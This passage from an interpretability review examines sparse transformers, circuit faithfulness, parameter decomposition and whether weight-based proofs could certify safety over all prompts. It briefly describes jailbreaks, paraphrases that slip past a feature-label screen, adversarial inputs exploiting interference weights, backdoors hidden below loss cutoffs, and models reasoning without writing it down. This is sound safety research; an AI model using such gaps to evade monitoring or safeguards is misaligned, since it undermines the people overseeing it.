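The baseline figures are surprisingly high and hard to reconcile with the dense tables of weights in other studies. Each layer had 12,288 features, so if a feature's outgoing weights were normally distributed, the five largest would make up only about 0.2% of the total. Kaneko and colleagues also caution that their measure overlaps with their training objective, so it can't establish that the connections are interpretable. Their weights cover only one layer at a time and leave out the rule that selects which features are active.

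### Language models with few nonzero weights

Researchers can also make the language model itself sparse, which removes the need for a transcoder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of entries kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The updates still covered every weight, so a weight set to zero could become nonzero again.

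Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few channels, which are the entries of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. It also makes most virtual weights between neurons exactly zero, because the inner product of two vectors is zero if they have no nonzero entry in common. If two neurons each used five out of 1,000 channels at random, they would share a channel about 2.5% of the time.

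To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and channels) that could perform the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

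A second circuit determines whether a list should end in "]" or "]]". One attention head averages an opening-bracket signal over the preceding text, and another detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This explanation predicts two mistakes, and the researchers observed both. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make the model close a flat list with "]]", and a very long nested list can dilute the average so much that the model writes only "]". Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

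These circuits came from known tasks, but a global map would have to be readable without one. Gao and colleagues estimated how hard that would be by counting all the connections of the main components. In the quotation circuit, these components have 41 connections, and the task uses nine of them, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could find the circuit from the weights alone. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and smaller components left out of the explanation add another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without data from the task.

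Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, in both training and use. Making the matrices larger without adding nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment worked less well. If bridges become reliable, researchers could study a sparse model, which is easier to understand, in place of a dense one. But each of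 these tests changed a single channel, and neither compared the two models' connections.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But four tests suggested that they did not show what the models really do:

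- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and works only because the remaining nodes carry almost no signal except on names.
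- **Changed roles.** One node is active on male names in the full model but responds to female names in the circuit.
- **Different generalisation.** In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the answer "him" matches the first name, but it is also the opposite gender to the second. Drori pruned only on sentences with one name of each gender, so either rule would work. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%.

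Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the final residual stream, so the last normalisation step amplifies what is left, and a few nodes can have the same effect as many. Fixing the normalisation factors at their original values produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that training sparse models is a mistake. Unlike the original, the replication set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post reported that setting nodes to zero had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments.

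With enough nodes to choose from, a search can delete a set whose effects happen to cancel in just the way needed for the right answer. Another reply therefore suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete, and a circuit passes only if it works whichever ones are deleted.

The objection applies to which connections a task uses, not to the connections themselves, which in a sparse model are the model's actual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided task circuits and asked when each weight matters across ordinary text. They removed one weight, collected the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered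 at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and hold up on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

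For example, one weight in the code model matters on the words "import" and "from". Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have lacked one because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does.

### Splitting the parameters instead of the activations

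Parameter decomposition also works on an ordinary, already trained model, but its units are parts of a layer's weights rather than features trained to imitate the layer. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. In APD, the parts must add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and the model must need only a few of them at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) wrote that APD took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use, and they proposed a successor in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD).

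The 2026 version, VPD, is the first of these methods to decompose a full language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top,$$

where each subcomponent *c* reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. A small remainder makes the sum exact. A second network estimates which subcomponents are needed at each token. Training then removes the others in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and adjusts the subcomponents so that the output changes as little as possible. This guards against the cancelling deletions that can make a pruned circuit look better than it is. The announcement of the work reports that the adversarial removals seemed important for finding the right nodes in attribution graphs as well.

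The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had passed after about 12% of its training. The adversarial guarantee is also limited, because a longer search for damaging combinations still destroyed the output.

VPD has two advantages for reading global weights. It seems to avoid feature splitting, since the number of subcomponents in use barely changed when the researchers allowed eight times as many. It also covers attention. In the second layer, a single pair of subcomponents directs several heads towards recent tokens, and the strength of this interaction at each distance can be calculated from the weights. The sign of the interaction, however, depends on how the subcomponents typically activate, which the researchers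 had to measure on data.

But VPD trains for few active subcomponents, not for few connections between them. The inner product of one subcomponent's output direction and a later one's input direction is still a virtual weight. Turner and colleagues expect these weights to show similar interference, because they pass through the same residual stream. They did not test this, but the number of subcomponents supports it. Every subcomponent in the four-layer model reads from or writes to the residual stream, so about 10,000 directions share 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise expect superposition to cause more interactions than matter for the output, so a global map of subcomponents would still need a way to filter its weights.

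## Could global weights support a safety claim about all inputs?

Testing can't show that a language model will never do something, because there are too many prompts to try. Even the one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* accepts about $10^{3699}$ different prompts of 1,024 tokens. A virtual weight is the same for every prompt. If virtual weights described every interaction in a model, a researcher could start from a dangerous feature, follow its connections backwards and find out what can trigger it without testing any prompts.

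Suppose that feature *t* represents giving instructions for a bomb. The researcher wants to prove that

$$h_t(x)\le\theta_t\quad\text{for every prompt }x,$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the largest input that the feature receives at any token, and $\theta_t$ is the input it needs to fire. A weaker claim might also be useful, such as that a refusal feature fires whenever a feature for bomb requests does. Either argument rests on five premises:

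- The replacement model behaves like the original on every input.
- The weights cover every path into the feature, including those through attention.
- The features' labels are correct on unusual inputs.
- Researchers can set interference weights aside.
- The remaining weights are few enough to check.

### Transcoder error on unusual inputs

The scrambled request for malware, an Office macro that searches for passwords, shows how the first premise can fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the request, but a researcher with the complete table of weights could not have predicted the refusal, because almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node. The table would have been no more informative if the model had complied.

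Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike the text the transcoder was trained on. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards choose unusual prompts on purpose. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and have large errors on other inputs.

A proof could tolerate transcoder error if researchers knew how large the error can get. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this with neural network verification, which calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and enclosed the resulting activations at each layer in a continuous region. A verifier then searched for the smallest δ for which it could prove that

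$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_\infty\le\delta$$

everywhere in that region, meaning that no entry of the transcoder's output is wrong by more than δ. They tested sparse autoencoders in the same way, comparing each one's output with its input.

In GPT-2, the errors grew towards the later layers, arguably becoming too large for meaningful interpretation. Ladner and Althoff also searched directly for inputs with large errors, and the errors they found grew too, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the proven δ was below 1.

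Even a δ of 1 is a weak guarantee for a single feature. Suppose a later feature's encoder vector has length one and 768 entries of equal size. An error of up to 1 in every entry can then change the feature's input by up to $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, before normalisation, which could easily decide whether the feature fires.

Training can reduce the errors. When Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to perform well over whole regions of inputs, the proven δ fell by about 90%. But each guarantee covers only one layer and the region around one sentence. Verifiers can't yet propagate a region of inputs through a complete language model.

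### Labels on unusual inputs

A feature's encoder vector and threshold determine whether it fires on any given input, but its label generalises from the texts on which somebody has seen it fire. A proof that a feature labelled "bomb instructions" stays inactive does little to show that the model is safe if the model can represent bomb instructions with other features.

Ladner and Althoff tested how much the active features change when the wording of a sentence does. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after three kinds of paraphrase. The averages below cover the transcoders at all layers:

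| Model | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An index of 0.31 means the two sets, of 20 features each, share nine or ten. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens, but those for a paraphrase using synonyms concerned workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by their feature labels would have blocked the original and allowed the paraphrase.

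These results show that a list of dangerous features drawn up from one wording may be incomplete for another. For the retrained autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every paraphrase in the region. The transcoders weren't necessarily wrong, though, because the models themselves may have processed the reworded sentences differently. GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of the cases where only one word differed. Some of the synonyms, which came from a dictionary database, may also have changed the meaning.

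### Bounding the paths through attention

Virtual weights leave out attention, which can determine whether a safeguard works. In the jailbreak that spelled out "bomb" from the first letters of other words, the model had a connection to refusal, but attention apparently failed to combine the word with the request in time.

A safety proof does not have to explain attention patterns, because it can allow for all of them. A head's attention fractions add up to one, so what it carries from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is a weighted average over the tokens. With $O_{st}$ for the OV weight,

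$$\sum_p \alpha_{qp}\,a_s(p)\,O_{st}\ \le\ \max_p\, a_s(p)\,O_{st}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the attention pattern, so the proof must assume that every head attends to the worst possible token. In GPT-2 small, 96 heads lie between a feature in layer 0 and one in layer 8. If each could contribute up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total of 9.6, even if most of these heads attend elsewhere on every real prompt. Chains of several heads add further terms.

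### Raw weights and corrected weights

Raw virtual weights are the same for every input, but they include interference. ERA and TWERA make the connections easier to read by using statistics from a dataset, so their scores describe only the kind of text in that dataset. The refusal map used TWERA, so it shows which harms usually lead to refusal but doesn't show which requests could avoid it.

Suppose two features were never active together in 150 million tokens, so their ERA score is zero. If the tokens were independent samples, we could be 95% confident that the features are active together on fewer than one in 50 million tokens of similar text. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day could still encounter up to 20,000 such cases daily. The sample gives no limit for text that an attacker has chosen.

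Co-activation scores also miss inhibition, so a researcher who deletes low-scoring connections could delete the one that keeps a dangerous feature silent.

Keeping all the raw weights avoids these problems, but then a proof has to account for how interference could add up. With ten million random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the accidental input from 88 active features is usually about 0.3. But if an attacker could choose which 88 features are active, it could exceed 12, far more than enough to activate a target with a threshold of 2.

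Perhaps no prompt activates those 88 features together. To prove this, researchers would have to know which combinations of features are possible, which is the hardest part of the problem. The possible combinations depend on all the earlier layers and attention patterns, so the table of weights isn't enough to determine them.

### Is it safe to ignore interference?

In their 2025 note on toy models, Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when studying alignment, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. But they aren't fully convinced, and write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They suggest that it may be the pivotal question in whether global analysis is possible.

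One argument for ignoring interference is that it does nothing useful for the model. A consistent tendency to deceive users, for instance, would need many weights acting together to produce it. Training would have to create and maintain that mechanism, so its weights should be real ones rather than interference.

The note also mentions the main reason for doubt, the hypothesis that interference weights are one of the causes of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a network fail. Each interference weight may be too small to matter alone, but an attacker can search for an input on which many of them push in the same direction. The attack works even if training produced those weights by accident.

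Whether we can ignore interference therefore depends on the safety claim. Real weights may be enough to argue that a model has not learned to pursue a harmful goal. But to claim that no prompt can make it give bomb instructions, we also have to account for interference, because it affects the model's output too.

Even if alignment is the only concern, a cutoff based on average loss could miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. Suppose a weight needed for a backdoor improves the prediction by 5 nats, but only on one token in a million. Removing the weight would raise the average loss by 0.000005 nats. This is below the toy-model cutoff of 0.0001, so the weight would count as interference. A lower cutoff could keep it, but would also keep many more weights that do almost nothing.

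### The number of connections to check

A proof about one dangerous feature doesn't need the whole table of 47 trillion weights, because it can start from that feature's inputs. But those inputs have inputs of their own, and if 100 earlier features matter for each one, tracing back three steps gives a million paths. *Characterizing interference weights* concludes that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, so removing it would not reduce the number of paths enough.

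A computer could check far more paths than a person can read, but it would still be difficult to find a proof short enough to run and strong enough to be useful.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned interpretations of a model's weights into proofs about its performance across all inputs. Their models are tiny, with one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Because there are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers could test every one and compare the results with their proofs. The 151 models they trained averaged 99.92% accuracy.

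The proofs use fixed weights between tokens and outputs: each number's direct effect on each possible answer, its effect through the attention head, and the weights that determine attention. Gross and colleagues found from these weights that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence.

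Each proof has a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights, and the argument shows that this minimum is valid for any model with the same architecture. A proof is compact if its program needs little computation. The program saves computation by simplifying the parts of the model that the interpretation treats as unimportant, but the minimum must then hold even if those parts take the most damaging values possible.

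For example, one proof checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model answers all the relevant simple sequences correctly, it also answers the sequences that mix them correctly. Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
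| Check the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention rule | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path weights | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplification with a cruder limit on its error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

This is the closest existing result to what researchers hope to do with global weights, since knowing the weights replaces almost all of the testing. But these are lower limits on average accuracy. A proven accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong, although the average model is wrong on only about 13,000. To prove that a model never makes a particular mistake, researchers would have to rule out that mistake on every sequence where it might occur.

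The last row of the table shows how approximation error can make a bound useless. The matrix that determines attention between numbers has one component about 620 times larger than the next, so that component alone approximates the matrix well. But the full matrix is slow to calculate because it is a product of several others. Gross and colleagues simplified each of those matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so they could prove essentially nothing about the model's accuracy.

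"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" suggests that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers, a problem it calls compounding structureless noise. Interference weights pose the same problem. Their effects largely cancel on ordinary text, but a proof that leaves them out has to assume that they don't cancel, unless it shows that they must.

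Better interpretations do help tighten the bounds. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it had only its largest component, and their bounds were tighter for models where this was closer to true. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. Such estimates might be practical for larger models, but they would not protect against an attacker who looks for atypical inputs.

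### Guarantees for larger models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, because accurate and simple explanations give tighter bounds with less computation. It cites two later uses of the approach, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that circuits in image models match the full model within a limited region of inputs. It uses a verifier to prove that the circuit and the full network, given the same input, produce similar outputs for every input within a certain distance of the chosen images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching after even infinitesimal changes to the image.

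Hadad and colleagues' method can also prove that a circuit still works when the parts outside it take any values they could have in the region. This is much stronger than showing that the circuit works when those parts are fixed at zero or at their average. They also show that removing parts one at a time can leave a larger circuit than necessary, because the effects of two parts may cancel.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on every input in a declared set, and whether each of the circuit's connections is necessary. It explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and the circuits of Hadad and colleagues remain limited to small models, because such proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers.

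### Is complete understanding a realistic goal?

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is worth pursuing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track and might succeed before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who worked on sparse circuits, also defends this aim. It argues that the field has made plenty of progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits, and that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on.

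The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards work with more immediate uses. Smith and colleagues announced they would measure progress with experimental feedback.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have caused incidents that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

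These reasons concern urgency, so they don't show that complete understanding is impossible. But the new work doesn't require a map that holds for every prompt, as a proof about all inputs would. An investigator wants to know why a model acted as it did in one case, and a monitor has to recognise a problem when it occurs.

Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding networks directly. He argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field's outlook may be far better than he had feared. If researchers worked with neurons, the safety argument would no longer need its first premise, but it would still need the other four.

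testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to Cammarata and to related work at Goodfire, where he works. The reply recalls that one original motivation for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. Goodfire's evidence includes the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. That is good evidence that few activations matter on the text in the test. It doesn't tell us whether the removed activations would matter on a prompt that someone has written to make the model misbehave.
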